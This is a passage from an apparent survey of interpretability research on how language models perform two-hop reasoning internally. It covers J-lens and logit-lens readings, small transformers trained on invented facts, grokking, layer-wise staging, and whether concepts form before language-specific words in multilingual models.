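In the heaviest version, accuracy on the 50 two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Other abilities were almost unaffected, including answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging the sentiment of a text and finding an answer in a given passage. The researchers classify one-step factual recall as not needing the J-space. Their results support this for multiple-choice questions, but scores on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell well below those of the unedited Haiku 4.5. Trivia questions often describe their subject indirectly, so some may need an intermediate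 concept too.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model was much more robust when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The depth argument predicts this, because a written intermediate result re-enters the model at the first layer.

Beyond what the swaps show, the deletion suggests how much two-hop answers depend on J-space content. Accuracy fell almost to zero, which should not have happened if shortcuts outside the J-space could answer most two-hop questions by themselves. But the deletion is too broad to show that the model needed one particular concept, such as Texas, or that it computed the concepts in a certain order.

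Whether the model uses a readable concept also depends on the task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the question that accompanied it. The model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Across eight passages, the J-lens showed the name of the language about equally often in both kinds of task, but the swap affected the answers to questions about the language and left the continuations largely unchanged.

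### What the J-lens misses

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so for an intermediate concept like photosynthesis it can show at best the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried a variant, the template lens, for longer words and names. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a word, averaged the model's hidden states just before the word would appear, and extracted the direction that best separated these states from those for other words. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, they used this method to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, and the nationality the model gave changed from Russian to German.

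On 126 two-hop prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the J-lens found fewer of the concepts as their names got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early, as did the tuned lens. On a question where the intermediate concept was Mars and the answer was red, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards.

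That difference matters for claims about order, because the tuned lens can detect early signs of what kind of word is coming and fill in the most likely one, which makes the answer seem to appear before the intermediate concept.

The J-lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these early layers hold no concepts of this kind or the lens fails to read them.

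Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical reason to suspect the lens. Let f(h) be the average final hidden state, over the present and later positions, that follows from a hidden state h. The linear map that best predicts f(h) from h, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, has the slope

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. By a result of the statistician Charles Stein, the average Jacobian of f equals exactly this slope if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the multi-dimensional form of the bell curve. Under that condition, the J-lens is the best linear forecast of the model's later states.

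In real networks, the layers between h and the output are not linear, so even the best linear map leaves an error. Hidden states also aren't exactly Gaussian, so the average Jacobian differs from the best linear map. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Yan and colleagues found that both errors grew with a layer's distance from the output. An early layer could therefore contain an intermediate concept that the J-lens fails to show. This limits how well the lens can show when a concept first forms, but it does not undermine the timing control, which measured when swaps changed the answer.

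They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average Jacobian, and tried building the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs. Across six kinds of task, the average number of layer-position combinations where the intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens rose from 18.7 to 22.1, but on multi-hop questions it fell from 16.6 to 16.4.

On multi-hop questions, the count fell to 13.3 when they kept only the effect of each position on its own output. When they kept only the effects on later positions, it was 16.8, about the same as for the full lens. The J-lens seems to find an intermediate concept mainly through what the concept would lead the model to output later, which the logit lens does not take into account.

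## Small transformers trained from scratch

Researchers rarely know which sentences a production model saw in training, so they can't rule out that it learned to link Oshawa directly to Ottawa. They can rule out such shortcuts by training a small transformer on random facts they invented. The model then can't guess an answer from the names, and it can't have memorised the answer to a two-hop query that the researchers left out of training.

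*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that later studies reused. It has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each a meaningless token. Each entity has 20 of these relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, so there are 40,000 facts. A fact has the form (e₁, r₁) → e₂. A two-hop query has the form (e₁, r₁, r₂) → e₃, which leaves out the intermediate concept e₂.

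Random facts also make parallel addition unreliable. Suppose a model gave one point to every entity that e₂ leads to and one to every entity that r₂ leads to. The right answer would get two points, but so would almost two wrong answers on average, because each relation leads to about 190 of the 2,000 entities. A model that picked at random among the tied answers would be right less than half the time, so near-perfect accuracy on held-out queries is good evidence of two lookups.

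### How the second lookup forms

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on all 40,000 facts individually and on two-hop queries built from 95% of them (the practised facts). The model saw the other 5% (the isolated facts) only individually.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data but correctly answered at most 9.2% of the held-back queries about practised facts. Accuracy on those queries then rose to nearly 100% over about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call it grokking when a model improves like this long after memorising its training data.

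The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop training queries to practised facts, which was 7.2 in this run. With a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on held-out queries before it finished fitting the training data. But at that ratio, the training set contains about 95% of all possible chains of practised facts. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not speed up grokking.

Using the logit lens and activation patching, Wang and colleagues found that the trained model works in two stages:

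1. The layers up to layer 5 look up e₂ and leave it at the position of r₁. Meanwhile, r₂ stays at its own position.
2. The layers above layer 5 combine e₂ with r₂ and produce e₃ at the position of r₂.

When grokking began, the logit lens could already decode e₂ from the hidden state at the position of r₁, but replacing that hidden state had little effect on the answer. This effect grew much larger during grokking, so the model represented the intermediate concept, e₂, well before relying on it to answer.

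Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the model has to store. A model that memorises everything has to store 273,600 two-hop answers as well as the facts, while one that composes needs at most two copies of the 40,000 facts. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the solution that stores less, and grokking did come sooner when they increased the penalty.

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tracked the change across layers in a model of the same size. By layer 5, the logit lens gave e₂ a high probability at the position of r₁. From layer 6 onwards, at the position of r₂, the probability of r₂ fell and that of e₃ rose.

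After only 3,000 steps, however, when the model was still memorising, the answer e₃ became probable before e₂ had clearly formed. Memorisation is almost certainly the cause, because the model couldn't yet answer new queries. Liu and colleagues found a similar inversion in Llama 3 8B on four-hop questions, but its cause is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues also blocked attention from the position of r₂ to the position of r₁, three layers at a time. Blocking it in the lower layers hardly affected two-hop accuracy, but in layers 6 to 8 it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. This is stronger evidence for staging than the logit-lens readings because it shows at which layers the answer depends on the intermediate concept.

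### One representation for each intermediate concept

Wang and colleagues had tested isolated facts only in chains where both hops were isolated. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested isolated facts in each hop separately and found three phases of training. The model first memorised its training data, then learned to answer new queries about practised facts, and later learned to answer queries with an isolated fact as the first hop and a practised one as the second. It never learned to use an isolated fact as the second hop.

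To find where the model represents e₂, they moved hidden states between queries:

1. Run the model on (e₁, r₁, r₂) and record the hidden state at the position of r₁ in one layer.
2. Run it on an unrelated query, (e₅, r₆, r₇), and insert the recorded state at the position of r₆ in the same layer.
3. Check whether the model now gives r₇(r₁(e₁)), the answer that combines the first query's intermediate concept with the second query's last relation.

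This method uses the same logic as the exchange of attention-head outputs that made Gemma 2 answer "Bern". In the small transformers, it worked mainly in the middle layers, and Ye and colleagues used layer 5 of 8 for their later analyses. It almost never worked during the memorisation phase.

Yet during memorisation, the logit lens recovered e₂ from this hidden state in 92.1% of cases when the first hop was a practised fact. This is because training on the single fact (e₁, r₁) → e₂ teaches the model to predict e₂ at r₁. A position can't attend to later ones, so the hidden state at r₁ is the same whether or not r₂ follows. Decoding e₂ there therefore doesn't show whether the model is composing facts.

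Over training, the hidden states for the same intermediate concept became more similar. Suppose ten different facts lead to the same e₂. During memorisation, the ten hidden states pointed in scattered directions. As accuracy on new queries rose, the states from practised facts formed a tight cluster. Those from isolated facts joined it later, as the model learned to use these facts as first hops.

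Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary for composition but not sufficient. In larger models and on three-hop queries, the clusters formed well before accuracy rose, so the model still had to learn to use them. The evidence that clustering is necessary is mostly that it and accuracy rose together, but Zhang and colleagues added an intervention. They replaced the hidden state for e₂ with one recorded from another fact that leads to e₂, and checked whether the model still reached e₃. The success rate rose along with accuracy, first for replacements from practised facts and then for those from isolated ones, which is good evidence for concept invariance.

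The model can learn the first hop without being trained on it as a separate fact. Ye and colleagues removed some single facts from training but kept the two-hop queries that used them. The model could still name the intermediate concept when asked for it directly, because other facts that led to the same entity had already linked that entity's cluster to its name.

Isolated facts joined the clusters only under certain conditions. The model reached the third phase when 80% of facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were, or when the researchers removed the practised facts in their single form. Ye and colleagues call its success with isolated first hops illusory because it depends on this accidental alignment and not on a general rule for chaining. But the model still reaches the right answer through a shared representation of the intermediate concept, as the sequential account describes.

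### Why the model must learn each fact twice

An ordinary transformer never learned to use isolated facts as second hops. Wang and colleagues trained one for 2 million steps, and it still failed on chains of isolated facts. Ye and colleagues trained a model on queries that used certain facts as first hops but never as second hops, and it failed new queries that needed those facts as second hops.

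The depth argument predicts this because the model finds e₂ only around layer 5, too late to use the facts stored in layers 1 to 5. It needs a second copy of the fact (e₂, r₂) → e₃ in the upper layers, and Wang and colleagues point out that nothing in training leads the model to store one unless a query uses that fact as a second hop.

Zhang and colleagues found that training on the single fact doesn't leave a copy in the upper layers, even though it involves them, because the lower layers have already found e₃ by layer 5. The upper layers only have to convert it into an output. A single linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced this conversion almost perfectly for single facts, but did much worse for two-hop queries. Blocking attention to the entity in layers 6 to 8 destroyed two-hop answers but had only a minor effect on single facts.

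Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested whether transformers need two copies of every fact to answer two-hop questions, without looking inside the model. They relied on an earlier finding that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. If two copies are needed, a model of a given size should be able to store fewer distinct facts.

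Suppose there are N people with R relations each, such as "boss" or "mother", and each relation leads to a random person. Specifying one of N people takes log₂ N bits, so the storage needed is

- N × R × log₂ N for one table of facts that the model uses twice
- 2 × N × R × log₂ N for two tables, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers
- N × R² × log₂ N for a separate entry for every two-hop answer

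With 10,000 people and 17 relations, these come to about 2.3, 4.5 and 38 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 1.1, 2.3 or 19 million parameters.

Johnston and colleagues trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions such as "What was Bob's mother's boss?" about sets of 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. From each model's errors, they estimated how much it had stored under each of the three hypotheses. The two-table hypothesis fitted the limit of 2 bits per parameter far better than the other two. When the models wrote out the intermediate person before answering, the results moved towards the one-table hypothesis, as the depth argument predicts.

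The fit is not exact. On single facts, the models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter, and the two-hop estimates fell below the limit for the smallest and largest models on each dataset. Johnston and colleagues say the evidence isn't conclusive.

Their tests with held-back questions also suggest that the models without written steps did not use a single table of facts for both hops. These models answered new combinations of facts when they had seen each fact in the same position in other two-hop questions. They failed whenever some part of either hop, such as a person or a relation, had never appeared in its position in a two-hop training question, even though training had included every fact as a single question. A model that used one table for both hops would have passed both tests.

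Small models can also get stuck before they learn to compose. When each person had 4 relations instead of 17, some models used up their capacity memorising two-hop answers one by one and barely learned the single facts. Composition would have given better results, but to learn it the models would first have had to forget answers they had memorised.

One of Johnston and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the other studies. Even trained probes could hardly detect the intermediate person in models that composed, and did no better than in models that memorised. The training format may explain this too. In Wang and colleagues' single facts, e₂ comes immediately after r₁, so the model learns to predict it there. In Johnston and colleagues' single questions, the answer comes after a question mark, so the model is never trained to predict the intermediate person's name at the word "mother".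 If this is the reason, the intermediate concept could be present in a form that the probes missed.

### Sharing weights between layers

If the obstacle is the missing second copy, sharing weights between the lower and upper layers should remove it. Wang and colleagues shared weights between the first four and last four layers, and the model slowly learned to chain isolated facts.

Zhang and colleagues studied such models in more detail. The table shows the models' accuracy on new queries, grouped by whether the first hop, the second hop or both used an isolated fact. An ordinary model stays near zero in the last two columns.

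| Model and facts | Both practised | First isolated | Second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama type, invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 type, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama type, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Sharing weights works only if the upper layers receive e₂ in a form that the lower layers' weights can process. In the ordinary model, the hidden state for e₂ at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the layer 1 state for the token e₂. In the model with shared weights, the similarity was 0.81. This model no longer needed a second copy, but it still did the two lookups in sequence, with the second beginning at layer 6.

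Zhang and colleagues also repaired an ordinary model by training only layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts. They fed in each entity and relation as the hidden states those layers would receive in a two-hop query. Accuracy on isolated second hops improved substantially, although the extra training included no two-hop queries. The model had therefore lacked the facts in the layers and form that the second hop required.

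### When the facts are in the prompt

A model doesn't need two stored copies of a fact if the prompt supplies it, because every layer can attend to the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer on such prompts. Each prompt lists five chains, such as A → B and B → C, in mixed order and ends with the first token of one chain. The model has to give the last token of that chain and ignore the other four chains. The tokens change roles from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorise the answers.

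For about the first 400 training steps, the model learned to pick one of the five chain ends at random. It could tell ends from intermediate items because an intermediate item appears twice, once after an arrow and once before one, and the two contributions cancelled out. After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model works as follows:

1. In layer 1, each item after an arrow copies the item before it, so B now carries a record of A, and C a record of B.
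2. In layer 2, the final position, which holds A, attends to the item with a record of A and copies B.
3. In layer 3, the final position attends to the item with a record of B and copies C, the answer.

This is the simplest form of staging, with one hop per layer. A chain of k hops would take k + 1 layers. The model didn't learn to combine hops in pairs, which would require fewer layers for long chains. Removing the MLPs barely changed the results, so attention did nearly all of the computation.

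To explain the abrupt change, Guo and colleagues reduced the model to three numbers, α, β and γ, one for the strength of each step. The attention that each step pays to the right item is

w₁ = s(α), w₂ = s(β w₁), w₃ = s(γ w₁ w₂), where s(u) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M)

and M stands for the competing items. Each step depends on the steps before it. If M is 40 and all three numbers start at zero, w₁w₂ is about 0.0006, so changing γ has almost no effect. Training makes little progress until the earlier steps begin to work, and then all three improve together. In the simulation, the error stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. The early phase of random guessing disappeared, as they had predicted, because the reduced model has no way to guess.

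They also tested Llama 2 7B on two-hop questions about invented names. Adding one distracting chain halved the probability of the right answer, and the model divided its guesses almost evenly between the ends of the two chains. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, it also answered well when there were four. This is consistent with the model switching to the sequential method, but the evidence is only behavioural, and another method of matching chains could generalise just as well.

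### From a rule to an answer

Two further studies trained small models to infer a rule from examples and then apply it. The intermediate step is a rule rather than a fact, as with the examples in the Oshawa prompt.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, gave a 12-layer model prompts with three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and the model had to complete the same pattern. They trained probes at the last position on ABA prompts to predict which of the two new tokens was the right answer, then tested the probes on ABB prompts. A probe would always be wrong on the ABB prompts if it had learned the token's role, A or B, and always right if it had learned to detect the answer.

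In layers 0 to 4, the probes always followed the role, and from layer 7 onwards they always followed the answer. Layers 5 and 6 were mixed. The answer clearly appears late, but the early result is weaker evidence for an abstract role because the test always used the same two new tokens. The one in role B was always in the last position, so a probe could distinguish the roles by recognising that token.

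Li and Webb tested whether the model uses an abstract rule by taking the average difference between hidden states for ABA and ABB at the third token and adding it to the hidden states of new prompts. With varied training data, the model then gave the other rule's answer in nearly every case. With a vocabulary of only 100 tokens and two rules, it did so in 5% of cases, although it answered ordinary prompts correctly. Training on ten rules raised the rate to 95%. A network made only of MLPs passed the same test, so attention isn't necessary. But the intervention changed every layer at once, so it shows that the model uses the rule, not that it computes the rule in earlier layers than the answer.

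In the add-k task from *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, the model infers a number k from pairs of numbers. Given "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," it should answer 6, since k is 4. Hong and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and one head per layer. Probes could identify k from the output of the second layer's attention, and the answer from the MLP that follows it. So the two steps can occur in a single layer, and recording only one hidden state per layer would not show their order.

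The representations of different values of k lay almost exactly on a line, ordered by k. When the researchers inserted a point between the representations of the smallest and largest k, the model usually added the corresponding number. It therefore uses k as a quantity. But the model has only two layers, so we can infer little from it about where each step would occur in a larger model.

### What produces staging, and what carries over to large models

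When a question needs two facts, whether the model looks them up in sequence depends on whether one lookup needs the result of the other. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. The model looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers. It handled isolated facts without difficulty, since both lookups could use the same stored copy of the facts.

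Even when the second lookup depends on the first, a model learns to compose the two only if this is more efficient than memorising the answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, composition required training on many two-hop queries per fact and, unless the layers shared weights, on each fact as a second hop. Yao and colleagues' small models, which worked through the hops of four-hop questions in strict order, also needed a great deal of training.

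It is unclear how far ordinary training text meets these conditions. Text may provide second-hop practice for a fact like Canada's capital in many indirect ways, such as by mentioning Ottawa in an article about Toronto. If so, composition should work best for familiar intermediate concepts, and large models do compose much better through countries than through years. But we can't tell from the small models whether this is the reason. Real facts are also correlated, which gives large models shortcuts that random facts exclude by design.

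Large models may also fail for reasons other than a missing copy. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), forcing a model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second did not enable it to chain invented facts.

A circuit found in a small model may not exist in a large model that does the same task. Li and Webb's small model inferred the rule with the same type of attention head that earlier work had found in large language models, but it applied the rule by rotating the representations of the two new tokens. The large models apply it with two other types of head. Ye and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary guidance for large models, whose knowledge is far richer and probably interacts in other ways.

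## Layer profiles of whole networks, within and across languages

Researchers have also profiled whole networks layer by layer, using many kinds of text. Abstract concepts tend to appear in the middle layers and specific words near the end, which can look like support for staging. These results bear on both the claim that layers have general roles, such as reading the input, working with concepts and choosing the next word, and the separate claim that a particular computation runs in order, so that a model reaches Canada before Ottawa.

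Evidence that layers have general roles doesn't establish that a model forms an intermediate concept before its answer. A model that has memorised that Oshawa goes with Ottawa might form the concept of Ottawa in its middle layers and turn it into the word "Ottawa" in its last layers. Its profile would show the same move from concept to word as the profile of a model that had identified Canada first. Ordered steps can also occur within layers that share a single role. When Opus 4.5 computed 21 and then 42, both steps fell well inside the layers that seem to work with concepts.

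### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides Sonnet 4.5 into three bands using the J-lens, which reads a hidden state by its average effect on the model's present and later words. For each pair of sampled layers, Gurnee and colleagues compared how similar the J-lens vectors of different tokens were to one another. The layers fell into a block covering roughly the first third of the network, a long middle block and a short final one. Four other measures place the middle band between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth:

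- How often the J-lens's top tokens include the model's next word. This is near zero in most early layers, rises slowly through the middle band and jumps in the last few layers.
- How far a few tokens stand out from the rest (the excess kurtosis of the scores). This is near zero in the first third, then rises, and falls again near the end.
- How often the same top token recurs at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions. This peaks in the middle band, where the readings outlast individual words.
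- How many dimensions the J-lens vectors spread across. The number rises sharply at the start of the band and again, by less, at its end.

One of their examples contains both an ordered computation and a change of role. They asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers, then "seven". In the last layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying. The step from "nine" to "seven" is part of the calculation, but the step from "seven" to "edly" is not, because the spelling of "crookedly" doesn't depend on the result.

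All four measures depend on the J-lens, so the start of the band could simply be the depth at which the lens begins to work. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a change at that depth without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors,

(1 − α) e(B) + α e(A)

and raised α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the hidden state had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

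In the early layers, the hidden state changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. With 30% France and 70% China, for example, it would lie about 30% of the way from China to France. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it lay close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at some value of α.

The network therefore does change near the start of the band, but the early layers may still hold concepts that the J-lens misses. For unmixed inputs, the lens began to show the country only a few layers into the network. The experiment also put the countries into the input, so it shows when the model settles on one reading of a word, not when it works out a country from a city. The edges of the band are approximate because Gurnee and colleagues sampled only 25 layers, which makes the transitions look sharper than they are. In some models, the change is more gradual.

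### Similar bands in other models

Earlier work inferred stages by changing layers and measuring the damage. Lad and colleagues (2024), among others, deleted and swapped layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) summarises the finding that models are highly sensitive to such changes in the first and last layers and much less so in the middle.

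This doesn't rule out ordered computation in the middle layers. Swapping two steps of a calculation should ruin it, but most text doesn't require a chain of dependent steps. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, note that interventions disrupting multi-step computation do more harm on maths problems than on many other tasks.

Shao and colleagues propose their own three segments of layers. The first turns language into concepts, the second carries out the reasoning, and the third turns the result back into language. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B the same questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, and compared the hidden states at the last position. The similarity between the same question in two languages rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell near the end. The similarity between different questions in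 one language fell and then rose again.

This is good evidence that the middle layers depend more on a question's meaning than on its language. It doesn't show that they reason, since a model could represent a question's meaning before starting to answer it.

Shao and colleagues also call some of the later reasoning layers idle, because their hidden states have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the previous layer. That label may be too strong. At a similarity of 0.95, nearly 10% of the new hidden state's squared length still comes from the part at right angles to the old one. Edits to a similarly small part of Sonnet 4.5's hidden states often changed its answers, so a layer that appears idle could still change the answer.

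Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested more directly for abstract content. They used word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule but share no words. They trained probes on what each layer adds to the residual stream for one vocabulary, then tested them on the other. The probes identified the rule best in the middle layers, where other probes were worse at identifying the visible words. Because the vocabularies don't overlap, the probes can't have relied on particular words, a possibility that weakened Li and Webb's test for abstract roles.

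They also removed attention heads from Gemma 3 12B. Removing the heads they had classified as combining information reduced accuracy the most, removing random heads reduced it less, and removing heads that mainly preserve information had the least effect. In Qwen3-8B, the combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers. This supports a general role for those layers in abstraction, but it doesn't show whether the model finds the rule before the answer.

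In a task from *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026), the hidden information is closer to an intermediate concept. The model sees a nonsense word such as "baf", answers "left" or "right", and receives a reward if the answer is correct. Occasionally, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A model that infers the reversal from one mistake can answer the other words correctly before seeing them under the new rule.

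In Llama and Qwen models, the lower layers encoded which nonsense word was present, while an abstract representation of the current rule was concentrated in the middle and higher layers. When Zeng and Wang trained the higher layers to organise their representations in this abstract way, sessions in which the model inferred reversals became 2.7 times as common, so the rule probably matters to the answer. The nonsense word is expected to appear first because it is in the prompt. Evidence of staging would be the inferred rule appearing before the answer that depends on it.

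### From concepts to words in different languages

In multilingual models, a concept also seems to come before its specific form. When a model translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, it could first represent the idea of a flower and later produce 花. The concept and the answer have the same meaning here, so the analogy with Canada and Ottawa is weaker than it might seem.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to such prompts in Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They avoided the tuned lens, which could have hidden any detour through English. In the 80-layer model, they found three phases:

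| Layers | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Almost every token is about equally likely |
| 41–70 | The English word dominates |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word dominates |

They found that most of the hidden state in the middle layers points in directions that have little effect on the next token. They suggest that these layers work with concepts, rather than translating into English and then starting again, and that the concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw much more English.

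Factual questions show a similar pattern. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on facts in six languages. When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer on average ranked first in the logit lens at layer 21 of 28, and the Japanese answer ranked first only in the last layers. In 21.7% of the failures, the correct English answer appeared around layer 21, but the correct Japanese answer never ranked first.

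To repair such failures, they subtracted the average hidden state for factual questions from the average for explicit translation prompts. Adding this difference at layer 21 raised the share of correct English readings that led to a correct final answer from 39.6% to 67.7%, averaged across languages. The conversion into the target language therefore seems to be a step that can fail on its own. But like the profile of the memorised Oshawa answer, this conversion comes after the fact lookup and doesn't show whether the lookup itself had two stages.

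### Exchanging the concept and the language separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the concept and the language can vary independently. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They recorded the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed the second.

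| Layer of the exchange (of 32) | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The last position carries the target language from layer 12, but it doesn't receive the concept from the word being translated until around layer 16. The model has to combine the two to produce the Italian word, so the earlier language information doesn't mean that the model forms this word before the concept.

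In a second experiment, they exchanged the hidden states at the word itself, from a given layer up to the last. The model then gave "book" in Chinese, so it could combine a concept from one prompt with a language from the other. They also averaged the hidden states for "book" over five prompts with different source and target languages, which raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. If the model had a separate concept of a book for each language, this average should have been a confused mixture. Averaging over prompts that used the same two languages did not raise the probability.

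Dumas and colleagues found the improvement in other models too, including Aya 23 8B, which the company Cohere designed to be multilingual. This is causal evidence for the sequential account's requirement that a model have one representation of a concept, however it reached that concept. Here the model reaches the concept through different languages rather than through different cities or universities.

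The order in which the concept and the language appear seems to depend on the task and the model. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied the multilingual models EuroLLM and XGLM in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* They took the last hidden state of an English prompt such as "France's capital is" and inserted it into a prompt in another language.

When the other prompt was the Spanish for "The official language of France is", an exchange in the middle layers often produced the Spanish "París", so the last position already carried the request for a capital but not yet the output language. When the other prompt was the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is", exchanges at somewhat later layers often produced the English "Berlin", so by then the position also carried the output language but not yet the answer.

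In this experiment, the general request comes first, then the language, then the answer. If these models had first determined Paris as a language-neutral concept at the last position and selected the language afterwards, exchanges into the question about Germany should often have produced "París", but they rarely did. "Concept first, language last" is therefore not a general rule, even in models that can share concepts across languages.

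The difference from Dumas and colleagues' result may be smaller than it looks. In a translation prompt, the target language is the task, much as "capital" is the task in a factual question. In both studies, the last position receives the task before the item that the task applies to.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) found another order in the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. They looked for passages that the model translated well in one language direction and badly in another, then moved the last hidden state of the good run into the bad one. To separate language from content, they compared this with using a hidden state from a successful translation of an unrelated passage.

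When the good run had English as its target, exchanging the state at layer 16 moved the output towards English equally well whichever passage the state came from. Whether it came from the right passage mattered only from layer 17. In a reading test with four options per question, inserting the state from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while a state from another question left accuracy near chance. The model selected specific languages other than English only at about layer 24. Qian and Scherrer report the same three-stage pattern in a Qwen and a Llama model.

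In Gemma, a non-English language seems to be determined after the content, whereas in Llama 2 the language came before the concept. One possible reason is that some of Qian and Scherrer's comparisons involved closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, which a model may distinguish at later layers than it does Italian and Chinese.

### Does English have a special place?

The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English because of how models scale their output vectors. A token's score is

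logit = |h| × |e| × cos θ

where |h| is the length of the hidden state, |e| the length of the token's output vector, and θ the angle between them. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that tokens from languages with a lot of training text tend to have longer output vectors. Such a token can therefore score higher than its translation even if the hidden state points equally towards both.

Small differences in the length of tokens' vectors can greatly change the tokens' probabilities. In Llama 2 70B, Wendler and colleagues found an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a vector one standard deviation longer than average is about 15% longer. If an average vector at some angle gets a score of 20, the longer one gets 23 at the same angle, and the softmax function makes its token about 20 times as probable as the other.

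The length of the output vectors can't explain the whole pattern. These vectors are the same at every layer, so if length alone decided the ranking, English tokens would also rank highest at the last layer. But length could still decide close cases in the middle layers. A simple check would be to rank tokens by angle alone, as *Language Confusion Gate* does to remove this bias.

Patching is a better reply because it doesn't read the middle layers through the output vectors. Qian and Scherrer could switch Gemma's output to English about eight layers before the model settled on other target languages. This is evidence of a real asymmetry, but the model still uses the output vectors to choose its final words, so a scaling advantage could make the switch to English easier.

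Models trained on less English differ in which language dominates their layers. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Aya 23 8B, which has a balanced training set, with Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. On a translation from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1's readings were mostly English until the end. Aya's included several languages, even Japanese, in layers 20 to 27, but English was still the strongest. In the Chinese-adapted model, Chinese dominated through most layers.

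In that example, English was the source language and Chinese the target, so the prompt could have favoured either. But across 54 translation tasks, Aya's mix of languages differed significantly from Llama's for eight of the 13 languages tested. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) also found less routing through English in the larger Aya 23 35B than in Gemma 2 27B. So the favoured language seems to depend on training. This doesn't answer the scaling objection, however, because training also determines the lengths of the output vectors.

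Other readings suggest a shared starting point that is not simply English. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), the English and target-language answers rose together in the logit-lens ranking before the target-language answer overtook the English one. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave the native-language answer more probability than the English one from layer 22 onwards. However, the English readings were more accurate in most cases.

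To test whether Sonnet 4.5 uses directions associated with English, Gurnee and colleagues asked it in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. When they replaced the "big" and "bigger" directions with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long").

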